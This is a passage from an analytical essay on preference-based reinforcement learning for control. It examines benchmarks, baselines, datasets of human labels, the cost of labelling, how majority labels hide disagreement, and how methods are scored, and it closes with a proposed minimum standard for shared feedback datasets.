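Rajaram and colleagues used both sets to test SARA (2025). It puts the preferred clips in one pile and the rejected clips in another, then trains a network to summarise each pile. The reward for a new piece of behaviour is its similarity to the summary of the preferred pile. A single wrong answer matters less because it adds one odd clip to a large pile. With the original labels, SARA averaged 77.8 over six datasets and the Preference Transformer averaged 76.8. The researchers then applied *B-Pref*'s idea of a mistake to the human labels by reversing 20 per cent of the answers at random,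 and the averages fell to 77.7 and 67.0.

The group report that SARA's advantage over every baseline is statistically significant (p < 0.01). The test uses 24 results, from six datasets at four error rates each. But results from the same dataset share the same recordings and mostly the same answers, so they aren't independent, and the evidence is closer to six results than to 24.

A more serious doubt concerns the datasets. On hopper-medium-expert, the Preference Transformer's predicted rewards had a correlation of −0.09 with the task's true rewards, yet its agent scored 89.6, while an agent trained on the true rewards scored 80.8. On one of the kitchen datasets, with 40 per cent of answers reversed, a version of the Preference Transformer with a noise filter had a correlation of −0.49 and still scored 46.4, compared with 54.0 for the true rewards. Correlation at single steps can be low even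 if a model ranks whole clips well. But these results are also what one would expect from the survival-instinct experiments, and Rajaram and colleagues didn't include agents trained on a reward of zero. Shin's and Li's groups had both recommended such checks in 2023. The datasets with human labels remained in use, presumably because researchers needed the labels.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, did run the check. Their method chooses its own questions. It trains two reward models and uses each to estimate V, the future return from the behaviour in a clip. It then asks about the pair of clips A and B with the largest value of

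|(V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B))|

in other words the pair on whose relative merits the two estimates disagree most. Disagreement about reward alone can waste questions. If two actions both lead to a dead end, a person's answer may settle which is slightly better, but a good agent would take neither.

A fixed file of answers can't test this method properly, because nobody has answered the questions the method would choose. Although the experiments build on the Preference Transformer's code, they therefore apparently use scripted answers, with ten questions per task, except in a test on Atari. The table averages the normalised returns on the seven Meta-World tasks for which the paper reports a reward of zero.

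| Source of reward | Average |
| --- | --- |
| OPRIDE | 60.2 |
| IDRL, an earlier method that chooses questions | 45.7 |
| Zero at every step | 36.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 26.9 |
| OPRL | 12.2 |

OPRIDE did substantially better on average than a reward that carried no information, though on pushing an object it led by only 59.1 to 57.5. Two well-known baselines did worse than the uninformative reward. Kim's group had trained the Preference Transformer on at least 100 questions per dataset, so ten questions may be too few for it. Researchers run a familiar method as the default baseline because readers expect it, even in conditions its designers never intended, and this makes the new method look better than it would against a suitable baseline.

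An error in a shared dataset can also persist across studies. An's group found and fixed a serious bug in how AntMaze sets the goal position. Rajaram and colleagues report that leading offline algorithms scored below 12 after the fix, even with the true reward, and they left AntMaze out for this reason. The scores of around 50 in the Preference Transformer and Uni-RLHF experiments are therefore hard to interpret. In 2026, Yang and colleagues still reported an average of 56.8 on the standard AntMaze data, presumably with the bug present.

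For VOTP, the third recent method, Luu and colleagues kept Kim's pairs of clips but mostly used scripted answers, "following common practice". They compare VOTP with eight other methods, but not with the Preference Transformer, the method Kim's dataset was collected for.

### Why most feedback is pairwise

Nearly all of this work uses comparisons. Uni-RLHF has one set of attribute answers and no sets of ratings or visual feedback, so researchers who want to study ratings or visual feedback must first recruit people to provide them. But the preference for comparisons predates benchmarks. Christiano's group chose comparisons in 2017, before any shared data existed, partly because people found them easier to give than scores.

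Comparisons may also work better than ratings. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) used an existing set of ratings from 50 people, who each spent 25 minutes watching an agent across three games and rating it continuously. Ratings seem to drift, because people reward an agent for trying at first and later expect it to succeed. Ji and Chen therefore converted the ratings to comparisons between moments close together. Ten ratings in a row, covering five seconds, make 45 pairs, and two ratings that differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale count as a tie. They then trained a reward model for each person and had the 50 models vote on each pair. Agents trained on the votes did better than agents trained directly on the ratings and, in the harder games, better than agents trained on a reward written by experts.

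This supports the view that comparisons were adopted because they worked better. However, voting combines 50 people's opinions and the conversion creates more training examples, and both could have affected the result. The evidence for drift is weaker than the result. Ji and Chen plot similar behaviour with very different ratings, but the plots don't show when each rating was given, so readers can't tell drift from carelessness.

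When most shared data consist of pairs, methods designed for other kinds of feedback have to adapt to them. SARA doesn't need comparisons and could learn from clips that people had simply marked as good. The SARA paper still tested it on pairs, which had to be split up. The paper adds that SARA could learn several standards at once, such as fast and slow walking, but that testing this would require new datasets. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) does use good-or-bad labels for single clips. Its baselines came from language-model research and from work on comparisons, so they had to be adapted before they could be used. Using another type of feedback therefore takes a modest amount of extra work.

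### Six recent papers

The table summarises the six papers from 2024 to 2026 that the sections above draw on most. They are a convenience sample, and most were included because they derive from PEBBLE or the Preference Transformer, so they can't show how common such work is in the field.

| Paper | Tasks | Source of labels | Human labellers | Main baselines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2024 | 3 locomotion, 3 robot-arm | scripted, with mistakes | 5 students, on one extra task | PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE, MRN |
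| Cao and colleagues, 2025 | 2 locomotion, 6 robot-arm (2 from images) | scripted | 5 volunteers, on one extra task | PEBBLE, SURF, MRN |
| Rajaram and colleagues, 2025 | 8 D4RL datasets | existing human labels, some reversed | no new ones | Preference Transformer, DPPO |
| Ji and Chen, 2025 | 3 visual games | existing human ratings | 50, from an earlier study | a model that predicts ratings |
| Yang and colleagues, 2026 | Meta-World, D4RL, 5 Atari games | scripted; human on Atari | 15, on Atari only | OPRL, Preference Transformer, IDRL |
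| Luu and colleagues, 2026 | 4 D4RL, 4 Meta-World, 2 real-robot | scripted; existing human labels for one D4RL dataset; human on the real robot | 1 in the main experiments, on the real robot | 8 methods, including SURF and DPPO |

A sample like this can show that a practice exists, but not how common it is. In this sample, papers often use people's answers as a side test after the main results, and some reuse older human data. Exceptions include Ji and Chen, who rely entirely on human data, and OPRIDE, for which 15 people each made 50 comparisons per Atari game.

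Some recent work deliberately avoids using human answers. *SPLC* (2026), a method for robots that move through crowds, generates preference labels automatically from written criteria, on the grounds that people struggle to provide enough accurate ones.

### Concentration and the benchmark lottery

Machine-learning researchers often rely on a few datasets. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), by Bernard Koch and colleagues, traced dataset use from 2015 to 2020 through records from Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to the datasets they used. It measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all datasets get equal use and approaches 1 if a single dataset gets all of it. Concentration increased within most research communities, and many communities borrowed datasets built for other tasks. Natural-language processing was an exception, since its researchers created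 and used new datasets more often. Across the field, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use.

Preference-based RL fits part of this description. D4RL was built for offline RL and Meta-World for learning many tasks at once, and neither was meant for human feedback. The task of sweeping a puck into a hole appears in four of the six papers in the table. But Koch's group measured much larger communities, and nobody seems to have done the same calculation for preference-based RL.

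Concentration needn't be permanent, or even typical of new benchmarks. Simon Ott and colleagues (2022) examined 3,765 benchmarks in vision and language and found that many were never widely used, while scores on a large share of the others quickly approached the maximum.

The harm from concentration depends on whether another choice of tasks would have favoured other methods. Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues examined this in *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) by taking existing scores on collections of tasks, such as the language benchmark SuperGLUE, and ranking the models again using only some of the tasks. The rankings often changed, including which model came first.

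The VOTP results show the same effect in control. Luu and colleagues tested nine methods on four D4RL and four Meta-World datasets, with ten labelled pairs per dataset. The table lists six of the nine, with ranks in brackets.

| Method | D4RL average | Meta-World average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VOTP | 92.8 (1st) | 67.6 (1st) |
| FTB | 85.4 (2nd) | 48.6 (5th) |
| LiRE | 83.2 (3rd) | 64.0 (2nd) |
| Standard reward model | 65.3 (4th) | 31.0 (9th) |
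| SURF | 59.5 (5th) | 51.0 (4th) |
| APPO | 21.5 (9th) | 51.6 (3rd) |

APPO goes from last place to third, and the standard reward model goes from fourth place to last. For the eight methods other than VOTP, the rank correlation between the two columns is 0.06, so a method's place on D4RL barely predicts its place on Meta-World.

The SARA results allow a calculation closer to that of Dehghani's group. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six main datasets. With the original human labels, SARA has the highest average in nine of these combinations, the Preference Transformer in five, and DPPO and the Preference Transformer with a noise filter in three each. Every method tested would therefore have won on some plausible-looking benchmark. Some of these wins are due to chance, because many of the margins are smaller than the variation between runs, but chance would affect a published ranking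 in the same way.

Even when papers use the same data, their scores may not be comparable. Luu and colleagues trained implicit Q-learning on hopper-medium-expert with the true reward and report a score of 104.5. Rajaram and colleagues did the same and report 80.8. This gap is larger than those between most of the methods they compare. Luu and colleagues report the score at the end of training, while Rajaram and colleagues report the highest point of a running average, which ought to have made their score higher. The gap must therefore come from differences in code or random variation.

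### Other explanations

Open code is the strongest alternative explanation for why PEBBLE became a default baseline, and it probably mattered more than the benchmark. PEBBLE came with an implementation that others could extend, and Cheng and colleagues used the public code of all four baselines. Researchers who wanted a working system might have chosen PEBBLE even if *B-Pref* had never appeared. Similarly, OPRIDE uses the Preference Transformer's code without depending on its human labels.

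The D4RL datasets offer a better test of the effect of data. Kim's group labelled the medium-replay and medium-expert recordings for Hopper and Walker2d but not the medium ones, and the same code runs on all of them. If code alone explains which datasets researchers choose, later papers should use labelled and unlabelled recordings equally often. If labels matter, usage should have shifted towards the labelled recordings after 2023. In the small sample above, the two papers that draw on Kim's collection use only the four labelled datasets for locomotion, while Yang and colleagues, who don't draw on it, also use hopper-medium and HalfCheetah. Three papers are too few to settle the question, but anyone could extend the count to a few hundred.

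PEBBLE and *B-Pref* date from 2021, before ChatGPT made RLHF famous, so the success of RLHF in language models can't explain how this work began. It may explain why so many groups joined later, and why methods without a reward model, in the spirit of DPO, appeared in control from 2023, but it doesn't explain why they chose particular datasets. Uni-RLHF came out in 2024, when interest in RLHF was high, yet later papers often kept to Kim's older labels. If they did so to stay comparable with earlier results, that is an effect of benchmarks, though habit would produce much the same pattern.

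How easy a method is to run also affects whether researchers choose it. Luu and colleagues report that FTB, which came second on D4RL, takes about two days per training run, while VOTP takes less than two hours. A slow method is an unattractive baseline even if it scores well. One could separate this effect from the influence of benchmarks by comparing methods that are equally easy to run, only some of which were included in a benchmark.

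Citation counts won't settle any of these questions. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026) cites PEBBLE, *B-Pref*, the Preference Transformer, Uni-RLHF and VOTP, but a citation doesn't show whether a paper used the data, copied the code or only mentioned the work. The histories of public code repositories would be more informative because they record what researchers copied and when.

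An experiment would explain the dominance of comparisons better than a history would. Researchers could have the same people spend equal time comparing clips, rating them and marking important moments, then train agents on each set of answers. If comparisons produced clearly better agents, researchers would have little need to explain their popularity by the available data. If ratings did as well, the shortage of shared rating data would be a more likely reason why researchers have neglected them.

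## The argument for standardised human-feedback datasets

If shared labels influence which methods researchers test, it matters whether the field should build more of them, and what they should contain. The argument for building them has five premises:

1. Researchers can compare methods only if they hold the feedback fixed, because annotators, instructions and questions all change the results.
2. Scripted labels can't replace human ones.
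3. Human labels cost too much for every group to collect its own.
4. A fixed dataset can stand in for people who answer questions during training.
5. One dataset can speak for people who disagree.

If all five are true, the field needs shared, standardised datasets of real human feedback, and such datasets would work.

### Holding the feedback fixed

Yuan and colleagues argue that when people provide the labels, differences in the set-up or the number of annotators can considerably change an agent's final performance.

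In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), the statistician David Donoho describes how other fields deal with this problem. He attributes much of machine learning's success to the "common task framework", in which competitors all train on the same public labelled data and a referee scores their entries on test data that nobody else can see. Machine translation is one example. In the 1960s John Pierce of Bell Labs judged that the field suffered from "glamor and deceit", and US research on it almost stopped for decades. It recovered after a team at IBM obtained Canadian government documents in both English and French. The US defence research agency DARPA then set up competitions, and the standards institute NIST supplied hidden test data and scored the entries.

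Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, writes that researchers must also share code that others can rerun. He lists clinical research on human subjects as a field that lacks a common dataset, because few researchers are allowed to see the patients' records.

Clinical research also shows that the word "only" in the first premise is too strong. Medical researchers compare drugs without giving them to the same patients. They assign patients at random, so that differences between people average out. RL researchers could assign annotators to methods in the same way, but they would need a lot of them. Suppose each agent learns from one person's labels, its score varies with a standard deviation of 10 points depending on the person, and one method is truly 5 points better. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level,

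annotators per method = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10/5)² ≈ 63

With shared labels, both methods learn from the same people, which cancels much of this variation. Shared labels also let researchers compare methods from laboratories that never coordinated.

A shared dataset contains labels from one group of annotators following one set of instructions, and a method might win because it happens to suit those annotators or instructions. Testing methods on both Kim's and Yuan's labels for the same D4RL recordings would show whether a ranking holds with different annotators. More labels from the same people can't show this, so a second, independent set is probably more useful than doubling the size of the first.

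Donoho's historical evidence is weaker than his explanation. He observes that machine learning has succeeded essentially in those fields that used common tasks. However, many of those fields also had questions with clear right answers, such as whether two fingerprints match, and this may have helped as much as the shared data. The question of which of two gaits is better has no such answer.

### What scripted labels can replace

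A scripted teacher gives everybody the same answers, so researchers can hold feedback fixed without involving people. Donoho's successful examples include challenges with synthetic data. In one, more than 100 competitors looked for subgroups of patients in data the organisers had generated, so the organisers knew the right answer.

Lee and colleagues chose simulated teachers for *B-Pref* to save time. They concede that any one of these teachers may not match a real person exactly, and they suggest that other researchers combine several kinds of error in one teacher.

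A simulated teacher can only include errors that its designers know about. In existing comparisons, agents trained on human labels sometimes did as well as those trained on scripted labels and sometimes much worse, depending on the task and the reward model. A researcher therefore can't assume that a result obtained with scripted labels will hold with human ones. The second premise holds for questions about people, such as how much they disagree or whether their standards differ from the written reward. Scripted labels are better for finding bugs or measuring the effect of a known error rate, because they are free and the researcher controls the errors.

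Human data could also improve simulated teachers. If the same people answered some questions twice, researchers could estimate how often a person's answers conflict and how this depends on the difference between the clips. They could then set a simulated teacher's error rate to match, instead of using *B-Pref*'s round figure of 10 per cent.

### What human labels cost

Yuan's group describe crowdsourcing as costly. A rough estimate for their dataset needs three assumptions:

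- An answer takes 10 seconds, enough to watch two four-second clips side by side and decide.
- Reading instructions, answering check questions and replacing rejected answers add 50 per cent to the time.
- Annotators cost $15 an hour, including fees.

| What people label | Answers | Hours | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One task, one answer per question | 2,000 | 8 | $125 |
| One task, five answers per question | 10,000 | 42 | $625 |
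| All 30 sets, one answer per question | 62,000 | 258 | $3,875 |
| All 30 sets, five answers per question | 310,000 | 1,292 | $19,375 |
| Live feedback for 5 methods on 6 tasks, 10 runs each | 600,000 | 2,500 | $37,500 |

We assume the live test uses 2,000 questions per run. The figures for all 30 sets are slightly low because each question in one set covers five qualities.

On these assumptions, the third premise is false for short clips from a single task, because most research groups can afford $125 for labels. If a researcher paid $50 an hour spends 20 hours preparing the task's instructions, examples and check questions, that preparation costs $1,000, eight times as much as the labels. Groups would then save more by sharing these materials than by sharing the labels.

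Longer videos change the conclusion because each comparison costs more. BASALT's judges watched agents for minutes at a time and justified their choices in writing, which cost about $4.87 per comparison. At that price, 62,000 answers would cost about $300,000.

Live feedback is expensive even with short clips, because researchers can't reuse the 600,000 answers in the next paper and somebody has to be available whenever an agent is training. This expense keeps researchers from using human feedback. A fixed dataset solves the problem only if it can replace live feedback.

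### Labels on behaviour the agent no longer shows

In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) give a reason to doubt that it can. They argue that elaborate methods of choosing informative questions often did barely better than random choice because many of the questions concern behaviour the current policy no longer produces.

They demonstrated this on a simple task in which an agent crosses a 10-by-10 square to reach a goal. They trained the agent with PEBBLE, which picks clips from everything the agent has done so far. Whether PEBBLE picked clips at random or by disagreement between reward models, they typically came from places the current policy no longer visited. Feedback on those clips may improve the reward model overall but has little effect on what the agent learns next. The agent performed much better when the clips came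 only from its recent behaviour.

The full QPA method usually draws its questions from the ten most recent episodes and trains the policy more heavily on recent experience. It beat PEBBLE and SURF on all six locomotion tasks. Its performance fell when 20 or 50 per cent of the questions came from the agent's whole history. A scripted teacher answered every question without error. Algorithms that learn only from current behaviour, such as PrefPPO, avoid the problem of asking about outdated behaviour.

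A fixed dataset contains only feedback collected before the agent starts training. Hu's group didn't test this case, but their explanation suggests that the labels, though still correct, could stop helping an agent that keeps exploring. Suppose the labelled clips show early, clumsy walking, and the reward model learns from them that staying upright is better than falling. Once the agent always stays upright, the model predicts about the same reward for every clip, although people would still prefer a smooth walk to a jerky one.

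Old labels can also be misleading. If the faster walkers in the old clips also leaned forward, the reward model may reward leaning, and the agent may then lean much further than any walker in the clips. The general problem, described in Liu, Shi and Sun's 2026 survey, is that a reward model can be accurate on average over the labelled comparisons while optimisation pushes the policy towards behaviour that is rare or absent in the data, where the model's errors are largest. Ji and Chen suspect that people's standards also drift, so an early label may not reflect what the same person wants later.

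Offline RL largely avoids these problems because the algorithm stays close to the same recordings that the labelled clips come from. The fourth premise is therefore much more plausible there. Even so, many labels may concern behaviour that a good policy will never show. Suppose one clip in ten from hopper-medium-replay shows competent hopping. Of 2,000 random pairs, about 1,620 compare two poor clips, 360 compare a poor clip with a competent one, and 20 compare two competent clips. Those 20 contain nearly all the direct information about the difference between good and excellent hopping.

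The data that Ji and Chen reused suggest a partial solution for agents that keep learning. The data include people's ratings and a copy of each agent, with its networks and stored experience, saved when its human trainer stopped. Other researchers can resume training from that point, when the ratings still describe the agent's recent behaviour.

### Questions nobody has answered

A fixed dataset is also limited for methods that choose their own questions, because stored answers leave out most of the interaction between the method and the person. Liu, Shi and Sun call RLHF "as much a sequential design problem as it is a prediction problem", meaning that a method should also decide which questions are worth a person's time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Timo Kaufmann and colleagues, places the subject between artificial intelligence and human-computer interaction,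 and cites work on choosing both the questions and which teacher to ask.

The hopper-medium-replay recordings have about 200,000 steps at which a clip could start, so there are about 20 billion possible pairs of clips. Yuan's crowd workers answered questions about 2,000 of these pairs, or one in 10 million. If a method can choose any pair to ask about, the dataset almost certainly doesn't contain the answer.

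Pool-based selection is a partial remedy because every sampler could use the same stored answers. The benchmark software hides all the labels, lets each method pick, say, 100 of the 2,000 questions, and reveals only those answers. Yuan's disagreement sampler could work this way. It trains the reward models on 20 random pairs, picks 40 more, retrains and picks another 40.

Pools make good question selection look less useful than it is. If only one question in a thousand is among the best for a method, a random pool of 2,000 contains about two of them. If every method is allowed to ask all 2,000, they all end up with the same data. A pool also can't test an agent that tries out new behaviour in order to ask about it.

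A different choice of clips would help. Annotators could compare every pair from a group of 64 clips, which makes

64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 questions

so a method could ask for any comparison within the group. The price is variety, because 2,000 random pairs can include up to 4,000 different clips. However, if most clips appear only once, the answers can't reveal directly whether people rank clips consistently. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that the precision of scores estimated from comparisons depends on how well the comparisons connect the items. A dataset could include both kinds of question.

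Researchers could also train a model on the human answers and use it to answer new questions. That would make live experiments cheap, but researchers would need the model most for new behaviour, where it would be least reliable.

### What a majority label hides

Suppose 100 people compare a fast walk with a slower, steadier one, and 60 prefer the fast walk. A dataset can store this result in three ways.

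| Stored label | What the reward model learns | What the file loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority: fast is better | as large a gap in reward as training allows | the 40 people who disagreed |
| Shares: 60 and 40 per cent | a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 | who wanted what |
| One label per person | either of these, or a separate reward for each person | nothing about the answers |

The majority label makes this question look unanimous. Storing the shares is better, since something else people care about can outweigh a gap of 0.41. But if nothing does, an agent that maximises the reward will walk fast every time with either label, and 40 people will never get what they want.

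The shares also don't show why people disagree. Everybody may be unsure and pick the fast walk 60 per cent of the time, or 60 people may always want speed and 40 always want steadiness. A single round of anonymous answers would look the same in both cases. If each person answers the question twice, unsure people give the same answer with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while people with firm preferences always do. Telling the two cases apart therefore requires repeated questions and a record of who answered.

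The majority view in a small panel can differ from the majority view in the population. If 60 per cent of people prefer the fast walk to the steady one and the researchers ask five people at random, there is a 32 per cent chance that at least three of them prefer the steady walk.

Majority labels can also contradict one another even when each person's labels are consistent. Suppose a third of people rank three gaits in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No reward function can reproduce all three majorities, though one can easily fit any one person's ranking.

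In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Casper, Davies and colleagues distinguish problems that better methods could solve from fundamental ones. They class the inability of a single reward function to represent a diverse society as fundamental. Liu, Shi and Sun still list this as an open problem in 2026, because combining preferences into one reward can systematically favour the majority.

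Ji and Chen's voting method is the best evidence for pooling, and it helped most when some of the feedback was poor. But they could fit a separate reward model to each person only because the dataset recorded who gave each rating. They also scored the agents on the games' own goals. Voting can raise that score by cancelling out careless ratings, but a higher score doesn't show that the agents would satisfy people with unusual preferences.

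Individual labels carry a privacy risk, which Liu, Shi and Sun discuss for preference data and annotators' personal details. Researchers can reduce the risk by identifying people with random codes and leaving out unnecessary personal details. The language-model dataset PRISM shows that individual preferences can be published on a large scale.

The fifth premise is therefore false for majority labels. With individual labels, a dataset can describe its participants, but not people its creators never recruited.

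### Scoring against a written reward

Donoho's referee compares entries with the correct answers. Control benchmarks usually score the trained policy with the task's written reward instead, even when people provided the labels. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that real applications may have no such reward and call for research on how to quantify what people intend.

Hu's group describe this kind of evaluation as unbiased, which is reasonable for their experiments because the same reward produced both the scripted answers and the scores. But when people give the answers, a learner can score worse for following them faithfully.

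Uni-RLHF instructs workers to prefer a Hopper robot that hops normally to one that lands unsteadily, and to compare distances if both hop normally. The example below compares two hypothetical policies that stay upright for all 1,000 steps. The returns come from Hopper's reward formula, ignoring the tiny penalty for effort, and the scores use D4RL's scale. The share of judges is assumed.

| Policy | Speed | Landings | Return | Score | Judges who prefer it |
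| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 2.2 metres per second | unsteady | 3,200 | 99 | 20% |
| Steady | 1.5 metres per second | normal | 2,500 | 77 | 80% |

Suppose one method learns the annotators' rule and produces a steady policy, while another, with a cruder reward model, learns only that going further is usually better and produces a fast one. The benchmark scores distance, so it puts the cruder method 22 points ahead. A method that "cleaned" the data by reversing every answer that favoured the shorter distance would also score well. If researchers choose methods by this score, they will favour those that ignore human feedback whenever it conflicts with the formula.

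Labelling instructions that match the reward formula, as Uni-RLHF's do for Breakout, would avoid the conflict, but the labels would then mostly repeat what the formula already contains. As labels add more information that the formula lacks, the formula becomes a less reliable way to score the result.

One remedy is to have people compare the trained policies, as BASALT does. If 80 per cent of judges prefer the steady policy, 20 comparisons are usually enough to show it, since random choices would favour that policy by 16 to 4 or better only 0.6 per cent of the time. Close contests need far more comparisons, about 380 to estimate a preference of about 55 per cent to within 5 points. The judges should also follow the same instructions as the annotators, or the benchmark will again train agents on one standard and score them on another. Liu, Shi and Sun call human evaluation the gold standard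 but note its cost, which is why many language-model benchmarks now use other models as judges.

Scoring reward models on held-out preferences takes less work, is quick and repeatable, and favours methods that agree with people rather than with the reward formula. However, it tests only the reward model, not the policy. Suppose a reward model gives a steady hop 5 and a fast hop 4, in agreement with the annotators, but would give 7 to sliding along on one side, which no recording shows. It could predict every held-out answer correctly and still produce an agent that slides. Methods without a reward model need a different test, such as whether the policy assigns higher probability to the actions in preferred clips than to those in rejected ones.

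It makes sense to use held-out answers during development and human judges for the final policies. The written return is still worth reporting. If it conflicts with the judges' assessments, the videos should help explain why.

### Tuning to a fixed test

Any fixed test becomes less informative as researchers tune to it. Donoho warns that random tweaks can be enough to win a close competition. Suppose a group tests 20 versions of a reward model, all with a true accuracy of 75 per cent, on the same 400 held-out pairs. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 79 per cent on average, although it is no better than the others. Similar models tend to fail on the same pairs, so the real effect would be smaller.

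His earlier framework includes the usual protection, a referee who keeps the test data secret. This wouldn't work for D4RL, since anybody can download the simulator and compute the reward. Human answers are easier to hide, because the organisers can keep them on their own server and limit how often each group submits an entry. The organisers could also replace the test set regularly, since 500 new pairs with five answers each would cost about $156 under the cost assumptions above.

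### A minimum standard

Only part of the argument is sound. Using the same feedback for every method is the cheapest way to compare them, though not the only one, and scripted labels can't replace human ones in research about people. The premise about cost is false for short clips but true for live feedback. A fixed dataset can replace live feedback in offline RL and, if it includes a pool of questions to choose from, in some research on which questions to ask. It can't replace live feedback for agents that keep producing new behaviour. A dataset can represent disagreement only if it keeps individual answers.

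This supports shared datasets for offline RL, with the following as a minimum.

| Part | What the dataset should include |
| --- | --- |
| Questions | the clips and the rule for choosing them; random pairs, plus a smaller group of clips with every pair compared |
| Instructions | the exact wording, examples and check questions, with a version number |
| Individual labels | a code for the person and a time for every answer; some questions that everybody answers twice; rejected answers, marked as rejected |
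| Scoring | hidden answers for testing reward models; human comparisons of final policies; the written return alongside, with the result of training on a reward of zero |

The rejected answers matter because a filter may remove careful people who disagree with the researchers. The zero-reward result shows whether the task needs feedback at all. Casper and colleagues recommend similar openness for deployed systems, including about how developers chose and trained the people who gave feedback, selected the examples and checked quality.

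The labels for such a dataset needn't be expensive. For one task, researchers could collect one answer for each of 2,000 random pairs and each of the 2,016 possible pairs from 64 clips. They could also ask 50 people to answer the same 50 questions twice, and collect five answers to each of 500 hidden test questions. That makes 11,516 answers, which on the assumptions above would take 48 hours and cost about $720. BASALT's organisers spent more, about $870, on judging each agent in 2022. Researchers would also have to pay for human judging of the trained policies, and pay again for every new method.
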